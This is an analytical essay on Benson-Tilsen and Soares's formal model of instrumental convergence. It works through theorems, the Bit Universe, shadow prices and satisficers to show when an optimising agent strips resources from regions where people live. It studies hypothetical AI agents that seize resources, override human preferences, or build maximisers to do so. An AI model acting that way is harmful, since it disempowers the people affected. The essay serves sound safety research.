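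The one-line version covers this case because it compares whole plans, so it doesn't matter if the agent is temporarily worse off. It is also correct when the investment is not worthwhile. With only two steps before the final HALT, the agent could install the panels and collect the energy but would have no time left to build, so its best plan would be to put up the hut and leave the desert alone.

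Whether solar panels fit the definition depends partly on how long a step is. If one step lasted long enough for the agent to install the panels and recover the energy spent on them, a modeller could represent the project as a single action that takes in one unit and returns that unit plus another. This action would preserve resources, and the region would have a cheap lunch. With short steps, the theorems don't cover much of what people ordinarily call resource extraction, since oil companies burn fuel to drill wells and farmers plant seed months before the harvest.

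In the proofs, the requirement that every action preserve resources guarantees that the rest of the agent's plan never runs short. We can drop it if we check directly that the combined plan is feasible from start to finish. The remaining steps still hold, because they only compare scores. MIRI's informal condition, that the resources must be more useful than whatever is used up in extracting them, fits the one-line version better than it fits Theorem 2, because in a cheap lunch the agent gets back all the resources it uses.

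### From one non-null action to a stripped region

The conclusion of all three theorems is that a strategy contains a non-null action in region i. Getting one new item from the region at one step is enough, even if the agent takes a single unit of fuel from a deposit of a million and never returns.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares go beyond their theorems when they write, in their discussion, that an AI system with no preferences over a region "will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". A small change to the fuel example shows that this is not true of every agent in the model. Suppose the deposit holds five units, the agent has enough time to mine them one by one, and there are three building sites, each of which needs one unit and is worth 10. The highest possible score is 30, and the agent needs three units to reach it. Taking the fourth and fifth would yield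 net resources, but the agent has no use for them, so some optimal strategies empty the deposit and others leave two units in the ground.

Anyone living in region h could be much worse off losing all of the fuel than losing some of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes between pursuing power at all and pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

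The one-line version also applies to amounts. If some plan that takes at least m units from region i beats every plan that takes fewer, then all the best plans take at least m. In the example with three building sites, this condition holds for m = 3, because a plan that takes three units can score 30 and plans that take fewer score at most 20. It fails for m = 4, because three units are already enough to reach the maximum score of 30. To show that every best plan empties the deposit, one has to show that the last unit raises the best possible score. With five building sites, the fifth and last unit raises it from 40 to 50, so the agent takes the whole deposit.

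## What happens in a worked example, the Bit Universe?

The three theorems guarantee only that an agent takes something from a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a stronger conclusion in their worked example, the Bit Universe, where, under certain starting conditions, an agent burns almost everything in a region it does not value. The example is small enough to check by hand, and changing its numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on those conditions.

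### The rules

Every region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The values 0 and 1 stand for two orderly arrangements of a small part of the region, while X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can do either or both of two things in each region:

- burn one bit that is 0 or 1, which adds one unit of energy to its pool and turns the bit into X for good;
- flip one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which uses up one unit of energy that the agent has allocated to that region.

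The agent wants 1s. It gives each region i a weight wᵢ, which is zero or more, and its utility for the region is:

Uᵢ = wᵢ × (number of 1s in region i)

The score is the sum of these terms in the final state, as in the rest of the model. Neither a 0 nor an X adds to the score, but a 0 is more useful because the agent can still burn it or turn it into a 1. An X is permanent, so no bit yields more than one unit of energy.

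Physics offers a parallel to the way a 0 is as good a fuel as a 1 in the Bit Universe. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) explains the physicist Charles Bennett's idea that a tape full of zeros can act as fuel while it randomises itself. Someone who knows the state of a one-bit register made of gas in a partitioned box can let the gas expand and do work. This yields at most kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and leaves the register in a random state. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat, and the order in the register makes it possible to turn that heat into work. A known 1 is as good for this as a known 0. The parallel is loose because a physical register, unlike an X, can be reset, although doing so takes work.

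### Why the agent burns nearly all of a region it does not value

Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the other regions contain at least m 0s at the start, every optimal strategy burns either all the bits in h or all but one of them.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal strategy ends with two unburned bits in h, called x₁ and x₂. If there is still a 0 somewhere outside h, the agent could have continued, burned x₁ and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. This would have raised its score, so the strategy was not optimal.

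In the other case, every bit outside h is now a 1 or an X. At least m of those bits started as 0s, but h has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy, because two of its bits, x₁ and x₂, are still there. That is not enough to flip all the 0s, so the agent must have burned some bit y outside h. It could have burned x₁ instead, since every bit yields the same energy. If y was a 1, saving it raises the score. If y was a 0, the agent can also burn x₂ and use that energy to flip y to 1, which raises the score too. The original strategy was therefore not optimal.

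One bit of h may survive because a single spare bit may be of no use to the agent. Rescuing a 0 that the agent would otherwise burn can take two units of energy, one to replace the energy the 0 would have supplied and one to flip it.

The argument needs two conditions that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not state. The agent must start with no energy, or it might be able to flip every 0 without burning anything. It must also have enough steps to carry out the improvements. But they require slightly more 0s than the proof needs. With m − 1 of them outside h, the m − 2 units from h would still be too few to flip them all, and the same proof would work.

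### A case with numbers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no numerical example for this result, so the one below is new but follows their rules. Let m = 4, and let h contain four 1s. The other two regions each have a weight of 1 and together contain one 1 and seven 0s. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time.

Without touching h, the agent can burn three of the 0s and use the energy to flip three others. It ends with four 1s outside h and one 0 left over. Burning the last 0 would yield energy but leave no 0 to flip, so the best score is 4.

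With h available, the agent can burn all four of its bits and flip four 0s elsewhere, which makes five 1s and leaves three 0s. It can then burn one of the three and flip another, for a total of six 1s. No strategy does better. If the agent draws a units of energy from h and burns b bits elsewhere, it cannot finish with more than 8 − b 1s outside h, because it has destroyed b of the eight bits there. Nor can it finish with more than 1 + a + b, because it started with one 1 and needs a unit of energy for each new one. These two limits add up to 9 + a, so the lower of them is at most half of that:

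most 1s outside h = (9 + a) / 2, rounded down

This gives 6 both when a is 4 and when a is 3, and because of that tie, one bit of h can survive. When a is 3, the agent burns three bits in h and two 0s elsewhere, and the five units of energy are exactly enough to flip the five remaining 0s. The following schedule, in which the other two regions are called p and q, does this in four steps before the final HALT.

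| Step | Energy at the start | Burn | Flip to 1 | State of h afterwards | State of p afterwards | State of q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one bit each in h, p and q | none | X111 | 100X | 000X |
| 1 | 3 | one bit in h | one bit each in p and q | XX11 | 110X | 100X |
| 2 | 2 | one bit in h | one bit each in p and q | XXX1 | 111X | 110X |
| 3 | 1 | none | one bit in q | XXX1 | 111X | 111X |

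Theorem 2 applies here because burning is a free lunch (the agent can do it with an empty pool) and energy from h raises the best score from 4 to 6. The theorem guarantees only that the agent burns at least one bit in h, but the argument specific to the Bit Universe shows that it burns at least three.

### Giving the region some weight

If the agent gives h a weight of w instead of zero, each of the four 1s in h is worth w, and the agent loses w whenever it burns one. The table shows the best total score for each number of bits the agent might burn in h, first as a formula and then for three values of w.

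| Bits burned in h | Most 1s outside h | Total score | w = 0.25 | w = 0.75 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 5 | 7 | **10** |
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 3w | 5.75 | **7.25** | 9.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 + 2w | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 + w | **6.25** | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If w is between 0 and 0.5, the agent burns three bits in h. It no longer has reason to burn the fourth, which would add nothing elsewhere and lose w. Between 0.5 and 1 it burns one bit, and above 1 it burns none. At exactly 0.5, burning one bit ties with burning three, and at exactly 1, burning one ties with burning none.

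The agent never does best by burning exactly two bits. The first unit of energy from h lets it flip a leftover 0 elsewhere to a 1. After that, it needs two more units to add another 1. Each unit taken from h lowers its utility by w, so taking the first is worthwhile if w is below 1, but taking two more is worthwhile only if w is below 0.5.

Theorem 3, which covers agents that value a region a little, applies to only some of these weights. The agent's utility in h can vary from 0 to 4w, so the theorem guarantees that every optimal strategy draws on h if 6 is greater than 4 + 4w, that is, if w is below 0.5. The agent also burns a bit at every weight from 0.5 up to 1. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the agent can burn a single bit and keep the other three.

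### When there is less to do elsewhere

The paper's condition that at least m 0s lie outside h ensures that the agent has enough use for the energy. Suppose instead that the other two regions start with six 1s and only two 0s, and that h again has a weight of zero. Without h, the agent can burn one of the 0s and flip the other, for a score of 7. To flip both and score 8, the maximum, it needs two units of energy from h, so every optimal strategy burns at least two bits there. Some burn three or four, but others leave half of h intact.

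In this version, any positive weight w on h, however small, breaks the tie. If w is between 0 and 0.5, the agent burns exactly two bits, because that scores 8 + 2w, which is more than the 7 + 4w it would score by leaving h alone. If w is above 0.5, leaving h alone scores higher, so the agent burns none.

A store of energy has a similar effect. In the earlier case with seven 0s elsewhere and a weight of zero on h, an agent that starts with five units of energy needs only two more to flip all seven 0s, so it can leave two of h's bits in place and still reach the highest possible score. If it starts with seven units, it does not need h.

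Whether the agent must take resources from h also depends on how much time it has. Suppose it starts with no energy and has only two steps before the final HALT. Energy from step 0 becomes available at step 1, when the agent can flip one bit in each region. It can therefore create at most two new 1s outside h, for a score of 3, and it can get the two units of energy it needs by burning a 0 in each of the regions other than h. Some optimal strategies then leave h alone, even though the agent does not value it and there are far more than m 0s to flip.

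### Which bits does the agent burn?

The agent sometimes burns a bit in a region it values more and keeps one in a region it values less. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example with three bits. Bit x is a 1 in region a, bit y is a 0 in region b, and bit z is a 0 in region c. The agent values region b most, then c, then a. If x and y were the only bits available, the agent would burn x and use the energy to flip y. With z available, it does better to burn z and keep x.

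For example, with weights of 1 for region a, 2 for region c and 3 for region b, burning x to flip y leaves a single 1 in region b, for a score of 3. Burning z to flip y leaves 1s in regions a and b, for a score of 4. Burning z is better even though region c has a higher weight than region a, because x was already contributing 1, while z was contributing nothing and would have needed a unit of energy to contribute anything. The loss from burning a bit therefore depends on its present state as well as its region's weight, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that behaviour in the Bit Universe can be sensitive to both.

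Thorstad summarises the example differently, writing that agents will always strictly prefer to burn bits in lower-weighted regions when this allows them to flip bits in higher-weighted ones. The example with x, y and z shows that this is wrong under the original rules. But Thorstad also changes the rules so that the agent can burn only 1s. It then can't burn z, so it burns x instead.

The change also leaves the 1s in h less protected, because the agent can no longer use worthless 0s as fuel. In the first numerical case, with one 1 and seven 0s elsewhere and only the final state scored, the agent now cannot improve the other regions without energy from h, since burning their only 1 to flip a 0 gains nothing. Each unit of energy from h adds a full 1 elsewhere, so the agent burns all four bits of h for any w below 1 and none for any w above 1. At w = 0.75, it burns all four bits, compared with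 one in the original version.

### Does the agent ever leave the region alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent "does not leave region h alone", whatever its values are. They say the agent burns the whole region if the weight on h is small, and sets many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest if the weight is larger.

The first numerical case is a counterexample. When w is above 1, the agent's best score is 4 + 4w, which it can reach only by keeping all four 1s in h. It also has no energy to spare for flipping one of them to 0 and back. Every optimal strategy therefore leaves h untouched throughout. The agent values h highly, and h is already in the state the agent likes best.

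Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a narrower result about a region with positive weight, and it is consistent with this case. After any optimal strategy, h contains at most one 0. If there were two, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other, which would raise its score. This argument requires nothing from outside h except enough time. But the result describes only the region's final state, so a row of four 1s satisfies it whether the agent put them there or found them there.

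The narrower result still supports the paper's main worry. In the paper's example, people live in h and have complicated preferences about its state, independent of the agent's. Suppose they want h to be 0110, which is also its starting state. That pattern has two 0s, and an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in a region with positive weight, so no positive weight on h will preserve it.

With the same seven 0s and one 1 elsewhere, an agent that gives h a weight of 2 brings in two units of energy from the other regions and turns h into 1111. It ends up with one fewer 1 elsewhere, so it scores 8 + 3 = 11, compared with 4 + 4 = 8 if it leaves h as it is. An agent that gives h a weight of zero burns at least three of the four bits for fuel. The people lose the pattern they wanted in both cases, in the first because the agent values their region. The Bit Universe supports Benson-Tilsen and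 Soares's more cautious statement, earlier in the paper, that a region the agent values is "not necessarily safe from interference".

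## How are resources divided between regions, and why can the amount taken be the same for every goal?

Energy in the Bit Universe comes in whole units, so the number of bits the agent burns in region h jumps from none to one to three as it cares less about the region. Many real resources, such as energy, land and computing time, can be divided much more finely. With a divisible resource, we can use calculus to find how much an agent puts into each region it values and how much it takes from a region it does not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not calculate these amounts. The derivations and numbers below are new except where credited to others, but they keep the paper's assumptions that utility is additive and that the agent never miscalculates.

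### The last unit in each region

Suppose the agent has R units of a single resource and puts rᵢ of them into region i. The function gᵢ measures how much the region improves with rᵢ units, and wᵢ is the weight the agent gives the region. It chooses the amounts to maximise

U = w₁g₁(r₁) + w₂g₂(r₂) + … + wₙgₙ(rₙ), where r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R

Assume for now that returns diminish, so that each further unit in a region adds less than the one before. If the last unit in region 1 adds 2 to the agent's utility and another unit in region 2 would add 3, the agent gains by moving a unit from region 1 to region 2. Each move narrows the gap, because the next unit is worth less in region 2 and the last remaining one is worth more in region 1. The agent can gain nothing more by moving resources once the last unit yields the same utility in every region that receives any:

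wᵢgᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ if rᵢ is above 0, and wᵢgᵢ′(0) ≤ λ if region i receives nothing

Here gᵢ′ is the slope of gᵢ, or how fast the region improves as it receives more resources. λ is the shadow price of the resource, though no buying or selling is involved. It measures the extra utility the agent would get from one more unit used as well as possible.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived the same rule for two computer programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs faster with more memory, but the benefit shrinks as its share grows. To minimise the total running time, the system should divide the memory so that a little more would save each program the same amount of time. He compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure is the same on both sides. He called the general rule the "Resource Balance Principle" and applied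 it to the sizes of hearts and lungs, corporate budgets and the choice of which mathematical theorems to remember. Self-Aware Systems later listed it among the ways a rational system would try to use its resources efficiently. Omohundro was mainly interested in how a system divides resources among its own parts, but the calculation is the same for regions.

The rule can go badly wrong if returns increase. Suppose gᵢ(r) = r² in two regions with weights of 1 and 4, and the agent has 17 units. The last units are equally valuable when 13.6 units go to the first region and 3.4 to the second, but this gives a utility of 231.2, the lowest of any division. Putting everything into the second region gives 1,156.

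### A division with numbers

Now let gᵢ(r) = √r in both regions, so that returns diminish, and keep the weights of 1 and 4 and the 17 units. The slope of √r is 1/(2√r), so the rule requires

1/(2√r₁) = 4/(2√r₂)

This makes r₂ sixteen times r₁, so the agent puts 1 unit into the first region and 16 into the second. Its utility is 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17, and the shadow price is 0.5 in both regions. An even split would give a utility of about 14.6. Putting everything into the second region would give about 16.5, because the seventeenth unit there adds less utility than the first unit in the first region.

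With these weights, the most utility the agent can get from R units of the resource is √(17R). An eighteenth unit raises this from 17 to about 17.49. The gain is slightly below the shadow price of 0.5 because each additional unit adds less utility than the one before.

### Taking from a region with no value

Add a region h to which the agent is indifferent. It can extract e units there, but extraction uses up e²/20 units of the same resource, perhaps because the easiest deposits come first and the deeper ones need more fuel. The net yield is

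N(e) = e − e²/20

The slope of N is 1 − e/10. Extracting the first unit uses up almost nothing, but after the tenth, extracting more would use up at least as much as it yields. The agent therefore extracts 10 units, using up 5 and keeping 5. With 22 units instead of 17, it can raise its utility from 17 to about 19.3.

The weights do not appear in this calculation. If the agent swapped them and favoured the first region, it would spend the extra units differently but still extract 10. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants proofs of theorems would also both extract 10, provided that both can use the resource and face the same extraction costs. If V(x) is the best utility an agent can reach with x units, the agent chooses e to maximise V(R + N(e)). As long as V rises with x, it does this by making N(e) as large as possible, whatever the shape of V.

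Here, agents with different goals all take the same amount from region h, which is a stronger kind of convergence than the theorems establish. They show only that such agents will take something from h when the theorems' conditions hold. The stronger result needs a stronger assumption, that the agent is not yet satiated at R + 5 units. Suppose instead that neither valued region improves beyond 10 units. An agent with 17 units can then use only 3 more. Extracting any amount from about 3.7 to 16.3 yields at least 3, so all of these amounts are equally good for it.

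Even an unsatiated agent does not necessarily empty the region. If h holds 30 units, the agent leaves 20 of them, because extracting more would use up more than it gained. If better technology reduced the amount used up to e²/200, every such agent would want to extract 100 units and would take all 30. If reaching h used up 6 units, however much the agent then extracted, the trip would lose at least 1 unit overall, and no indifferent agent that can use the resource would make it. In each case, agents with very different goals make the same choice because extracting a given amount uses up the same resources for all of them.

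### The separation theorem in economics

Economists have a similar result about investment, called the Fisher separation theorem. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, a reference page on the history of economics, divides an owner's decision into two stages. The owner first picks the investment with the highest present value, which is what its future returns are worth today, and then borrows or lends to have money when it is most useful. The choice of investment does not depend on the owner's preferences.

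For example, two people each have $100 and can put it into a project that will pay $120 in a year. Banks lend and borrow at 10 per cent. Both people should invest, even if one is patient and the other wants to spend everything now. The patient one waits for the $120. The impatient one can borrow $109 against the future payment, spend that today instead of the original $100, and repay the bank next year.

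The theorem depends on the bank, because without a loan the impatient person would have to choose between $100 now and $120 in a year, and might reasonably turn the project down. Jack Hirshleifer, who gave the separation theorem a prominent place in his 1970 textbook *Investment, Interest, and Capital*, stated it with this sort of condition. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he assumes perfect competition and complete markets, and concludes that wealth alone should govern productive decisions, "without regard to the individuals' subjective preferences". Roughly, complete markets let people trade anything they might want for anything else, including money now for money later, and under perfect competition nobody's trades are large enough to move prices.

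In the regional example, extracting from h corresponds to investing, and dividing the proceeds among the valued regions corresponds to spending the money. The agent needs no market because there is only one resource, and it can use the units from h anywhere. With two resources, the amount taken can depend on the goal. Suppose mining h uses two units of energy and returns one unit of iron. An agent whose projects need iron may mine, while an agent whose projects need only energy will not. If they could exchange a unit of iron for three units of energy, both would mine, since each round of mining and trading would gain them one unit of energy. In the regional model, an action that converts one resource into another, such as refining crude oil into fuel, can partly replace a market. The argument that agents take the same amount for every goal is therefore strongest for resources they can easily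 turn into whatever else they need.

### When extraction has a cost in utility

Separation also fails if the agent cares about the extraction itself. Suppose it likes region h as it is and loses v units of utility for every unit it extracts there. It now chooses e to maximise V(R + N(e)) − ve, and if it extracts anything, it stops where

λ × (1 − e/10) = v

Here λ is the shadow price once the agent has the extracted resources. The left-hand side is the value of one more unit, net of the cost of getting it, and the right-hand side is what the agent loses in h. If v is zero, λ drops out and e is 10 for every goal. If v is above zero, λ stays in the equation and depends on what the agent wants elsewhere.

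With weights of 1 and 4, 17 starting units and v = 0.25, the agent extracts about 4.5 units. Extracting all 10 would give it a score of about 16.8, less than the 17 it gets by leaving h alone. At v = 0.5 or more it extracts nothing, because even the first unit would be worth at most 0.5 elsewhere.

Other weights give other amounts, as the table shows for agents that all start with 17 units.

| Weights on the two valued regions | Shadow price before extraction | Extracted if v = 0 | Extracted if v = 0.25 |
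|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.17 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 10 | about 4.5 |
| 2 and 8 | 1 | 10 | about 7.2 |

The agents in the last two rows would divide any given total between their valued regions in the same proportions. The agent with weights of 2 and 8 extracts more because it cares twice as much as the other about everything outside h, but only the same amount about h. How much protection a given v provides therefore depends on what else the agent wants, so the size of v means little unless it is compared with λ.

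Omohundro warned in his talk that a system built only to maximise its own performance would ignore "externalities", the economists' word for harm that falls on others. An agent with v = 0 ignores all damage to h. Setting v above zero makes the damage count, but only by giving the agent a reason to leave the resources where they are. A different kind of concern could give it reasons to rebuild the region, as the Bit Universe agent does when it turns 0s into 1s that the inhabitants never asked for.

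### What happens as the agent gets richer

With square-root returns and weights of 1 and 4, the shadow price is ½√(17/R), so it halves each time the agent's resources quadruple. At R = 1.7 billion, the shadow price is 0.00005 and utility is 170,000. Extracting 10 units from h would then add about 0.00025 to the agent's utility, compared with 2.3 at R = 17.

An agent with v = 0 still takes the 10 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that the existence of much larger energy supplies elsewhere does not show that an AI would leave Earth's biosphere alone, since it could use both. To show that, one would have to argue that stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields. The example supports their argument for an agent that is completely indifferent and never satiated, because R has no effect on the amount taken.

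When an agent cares only slightly about h, supplies elsewhere can matter a great deal. The next table uses v = 0.01, so taking 10 units from h lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1. It compares square-root returns with linear returns, where g(r) = r and each unit in a region is worth as much as the one before. With linear returns, the agent puts everything into the region with a weight of 4, and the shadow price is always 4.

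| Resources at the start | Shadow price, square-root returns | Extracted, square-root returns | Shadow price, linear returns | Extracted, linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5 | about 9.8 | 4 | about 9.98 |
| 1,700 | 0.05 | about 8 | 4 | about 9.98 |
| 170,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 4 | about 9.98 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.00005 | 0 | 4 | about 9.98 |

With square-root returns, region h is completely safe from extraction once the agent has 42,500 units. At 1.7 billion units, any v of 0.00005 or more is enough to protect it. The agent's concern for h, measured in utility, has not grown, but resources have become so plentiful that it would give up 200 units elsewhere to avoid extracting one from h. With linear returns, it would give up only a four-hundredth of a unit however many resources it had, and v would have to reach 4 to protect the region. The later dispute over whether an AI would care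 slightly about people therefore depends partly on the shape of the AI's utility function, not only on whether the concern exists.

Omohundro thought diminishing returns were very common, and they probably are within a single task. A chess program, for example, gains less from each extra second of computation on a move. But the robot in the example from Self-Aware Systems is rewarded for winning as many games as possible. If twice the hardware lets it play twice as many games equally well, its returns are linear, even though the returns within each game diminish.

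New regions can have the same effect. If an agent divides 17 units among 17 regions with square-root returns, each with a weight of 1, every region gets one unit and the shadow price is 0.5. If the agent then expands through space until its resources and the number of such regions it can use are both 100 million times larger, each region still gets one unit and the shadow price stays at 0.5. Wealth protects h only if the agent's resources grow faster than its opportunities to use them.

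A minor interest with linear returns is also enough to keep the shadow price above zero. Suppose the earlier agent, with weights of 1 and 4 and square-root returns, also values a third region where each unit adds 0.01 however many are already there. At R = 17, the third region gets nothing, because the resource is worth far more in the other two. At R = 1.7 billion, the first two regions get 2,500 and 40,000 units, and the third gets the rest. Because an extra unit always adds 0.01 in the third region, the shadow price can never fall below 0.01. If v is 0.001, the agent extracts 9 of the 10 units it would have taken with no concern for h.

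## Which assumptions does the result need?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes that the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region, that the universe is deterministic, and that the agent always finds the best plan. Rejecting one of these idealisations is an obvious way to resist the theorems. However, additivity matters much less than it seems to, because versions of all three theorems hold without it. The theorems depend heavily on other assumptions, especially that extracting resources from one region does no damage elsewhere.

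### Additive utility

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write utility as a sum in their proof of Theorem 2, but neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 depends on this. Both need only that utility ignores the state of region i. Write s₋ᵢ for the states of all the other regions. An agent that ignores region i then has a utility function of the form

U(s) = V(s₋ᵢ)

where V can have any shape. In Theorem 1, the agent swaps null actions in i for a cheap lunch and leaves the other regions as they were, so V does not change. In Theorem 2, let u be the highest V the agent can reach without resources from i. Plan b beats u, and a strategy e with only null actions in i cannot, so V(b) > u ≥ V(e).

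Theorem 3 needs only a limit, δ, on how much a change in region i alone can alter utility, whatever the states of the other regions. Let V(s₋ᵢ) now be the lowest utility the agent could have, over all the states of i, given the states elsewhere. Its actual utility always lies between V and V + δ. If V(b) is greater than u + δ, then

U(cheap lunch with b) ≥ V(b) > u + δ ≥ V(e) + δ ≥ U(e)

and e is not optimal. When utility is additive, δ equals the range Δuᵢ and this is the original theorem.

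For example, an agent might want a bridge whose two halves stand in different regions. Its utility is 10 if both halves are built and 0 otherwise. No sum with one term per region can reproduce this, because each half adds nothing without the other. Each half needs one unit of fuel, the agent starts with none, and the deposit in h holds two units. Every optimal strategy therefore takes both units from h.

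Additivity makes indifference simpler. If utility is a sum over regions, an agent is either indifferent to a region or not, whatever happens elsewhere. Otherwise, its indifference to one region can depend on the state of the others. Suppose a cabin is worth 10 in a wood and 0 among stumps, and the wood is the only source of timber. While there is no cabin, the agent assigns the same utility whether the trees are standing or felled. It still has no reason to fell them, because a cabin built from them would be worth nothing. The theorems do not apply here, because they require the agent to be indifferent to the state of the wood in every case, including when a cabin stands there.

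Additive utility cannot express this relation between cabin and wood, or the gardener's wish for two matching beds. Some proposed goals for AI systems are also not additive. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests rewarding a robot according to how much power people have, and notes that one of its axioms rules out additivity when there are several people.

A utility function over final states also does not depend on how an outcome came about. A building has the same utility whether the agent bought the fuel for it or stole it. A modeller can avoid this by recording a region's history in its state. Suppose the deposit starts as "full and untouched", mining changes it to "empty and touched", and the agent values "untouched" at 12. Utility is still additive and still depends only on the final state, but the agent is no longer indifferent to h, so Theorem 2 does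 not apply. Theorem 3 would imply that the agent takes the fuel only if the gain were more than 12. A building is worth only 10, so the agent leaves the fuel alone. The model can therefore represent an agent with scruples about taking things.

### When taking is more than a gain in options

In the model, having more resources never hurts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the general version of this argument as an inequality. A policy is a plan that can respond to events as they happen, and V(π) is now the expected utility of policy π. Let Π₁ be the set of policies the agent can follow at present, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of them. Then

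sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup" means the highest value that policies in the set reach or come arbitrarily close to. The inequality covers uncertain outcomes because V is an average over them. It holds for a pure expansion of options, in which the environment and the goal stay the same and every old policy keeps its value and costs nothing extra.

Finding a full can of petrol in the garage is close to a pure expansion, unlike drilling for oil, which has drawbacks of its own. The regional model can represent these drawbacks if they stay within the region or use up resources, but the conclusion can fail if they spread further.

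Damage to other regions is the simplest case. Suppose a river runs past the deposit, the agent values clean water there at 15, and mining muddies it. The agent doesn't care about the deposit itself and could use the fuel, but it will not mine because it would lose 15 to gain a building worth 10. The original model excludes this case because the river's next state cannot depend on what the agent does in h. A modeller could treat the deposit and the river as a single region, but the agent would then care about that region, and a gain of 10 is too small for Theorem 3 to apply.

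Mining can also take up equipment. An agent in the model acts in every region at every step, so one activity does not keep it from another. But if all its work depends on a single robot, the robot can be in only one place at a time. Suppose an orchard worth 15 dies unless the robot waters it on the day it would otherwise be mining. The theorems give the wrong answer if the modeller leaves out the robot. Listing it as a resource corrects this, because mining is then incompatible with the plan that saves the orchard.

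When outcomes are uncertain, a cheap lunch is no longer guaranteed to return at least as many resources as it uses. Suppose the agent has one unit of fuel and two building sites, each of which takes one unit to build on and is worth 10 once built. It can build at once and score 10, or use the fuel to run a drill that returns two units with probability p and nothing otherwise. The expected score from drilling is 20p, so an agent that maximises expected utility drills only if p is above one half. None of the three theorems covers this choice, but the one-line version of the argument does if we read "beats" as "has higher expected utility than".

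People may also respond. If the owners of the fuel would burn down the building in revenge, the agent gains nothing by stealing it.

Finally, the model leaves out upkeep. Suppose every stored barrel of fuel draws one unit of power per step to keep it safe, and the agent has just enough power to finish its building. If it stocks up on barrels it does not need before the work is done, it will not have enough power left to finish. Taking the extra barrels is then no longer harmless, so the tie that Theorem 1 relies on disappears.

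*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022), a critique of the model by a former data-centre reliability worker at Google, builds a larger objection from practical difficulties like this one. Real equipment breaks, checking it takes effort, and an agent can be wrong about what it holds. For example, a faulty sensor could lead it to plan on extracting gas from an empty hole. Neyer accepts that relaxing any one of the model's assumptions would change little. But he argues that decay, ignorance and dependence on outside suppliers could together make an AI gentle, because it might destroy something it needs by mistake. He suggests that its safest course could be to look after the people who run its power plants.

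Richard Ngo and Donald Hobson doubted this in comments on the essay. Ngo thought the argument counted against suddenly killing everyone but not against gradually automating people away. Hobson pointed out that reliance on human-made chips is a weakness an AI would try to remedy. Their replies seem right about the long run if the AI can build replacements, though that is a large assumption. Neyer's argument is strongest for regions that the agent depends on, or might depend on without knowing it, and much weaker for regions that the agent can see it does not need.

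### Satiation and the wish to be sure

The agent must also still have a use for what it takes. In a universe without chance, a goal with a definite end, such as putting up one building, satisfies this condition only briefly, because the agent needs one unit of fuel and has no use for a second.

Uncertainty can give an agent with such a goal a reason to keep taking resources. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the finished building has a hidden fault that makes it worthless, and each unit of fuel spent on inspection and repairs halves the remaining chance. The building is worth 10, so the possible fault initially lowers expected utility by 1. The first unit of fuel recovers 0.5 of that, the second 0.25, and the nth 1/2ⁿ. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent indifferent to h takes every unit it can get.

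Utility under this goal can never exceed 10, and only two outcomes matter, a sound building and a worthless one. For such an agent, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of success. Turner (2022), in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, tells Minsky's story of the theorem-proving machine in this form, with the machine seeking the highest possible probability of a proof.

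In the inspection example, a slight concern for h is enough to stop the agent. If it loses 0.01 for every unit it takes, it takes six, because the sixth adds about 0.016 and the seventh would add only about 0.008. An agent with a bounded goal is therefore not necessarily satiated, and the bound protects h only if the agent can reach it or has some reason to stop short of it.

### Agents that settle for enough

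The result applies to agents that look for the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the behaviour they describe. Designers can give a powerful agent a goal with the right incentives for the regions where people live, or they can avoid building maximisers. They cite Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal, perhaps the earliest of the second kind, that agents "satisfice", meaning that they accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold.

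The original fuel example shows that a threshold doesn't guarantee that a satisficer will leave the fuel alone. If the threshold is 10, only plans that mine the deposit meet it, so a satisficer must take the fuel just as a maximiser would. If the threshold is 0, all six sequences of actions meet it, including the one that does nothing. But five of the six take the fuel at some point, so an agent choosing among them at random would probably take it.

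With more fuel available, a threshold lowers the amount the agent must take but doesn't limit the amount it may take. Suppose there are five units in the deposit and five building sites, each worth 10. A maximiser takes all five units. A satisficer with a threshold of 20 needs only two, but a plan that takes all five also meets the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more worrying example of a plan that would meet it, which is to build a powerful maximiser and let it do the work. They call this "a surefire way to satisfice". To protect anything, a threshold would need a further rule, such as a preference for the acceptable plan that takes the least.

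### Impatience

In the original model, delay does not reduce a plan's value. An agent that discounts the future may leave h's resources alone if taking them would take too long. Suppose it can use the fuel it has to build a hut worth 7 now, or wait for more fuel from h and build a house worth 10 on the same site. If each step of waiting reduces the value of the house by 10 per cent, the house is worth 7.29 after three steps and 6.56 after four. The agent therefore takes the fuel from h if it can get it within three steps, and otherwise builds the hut.

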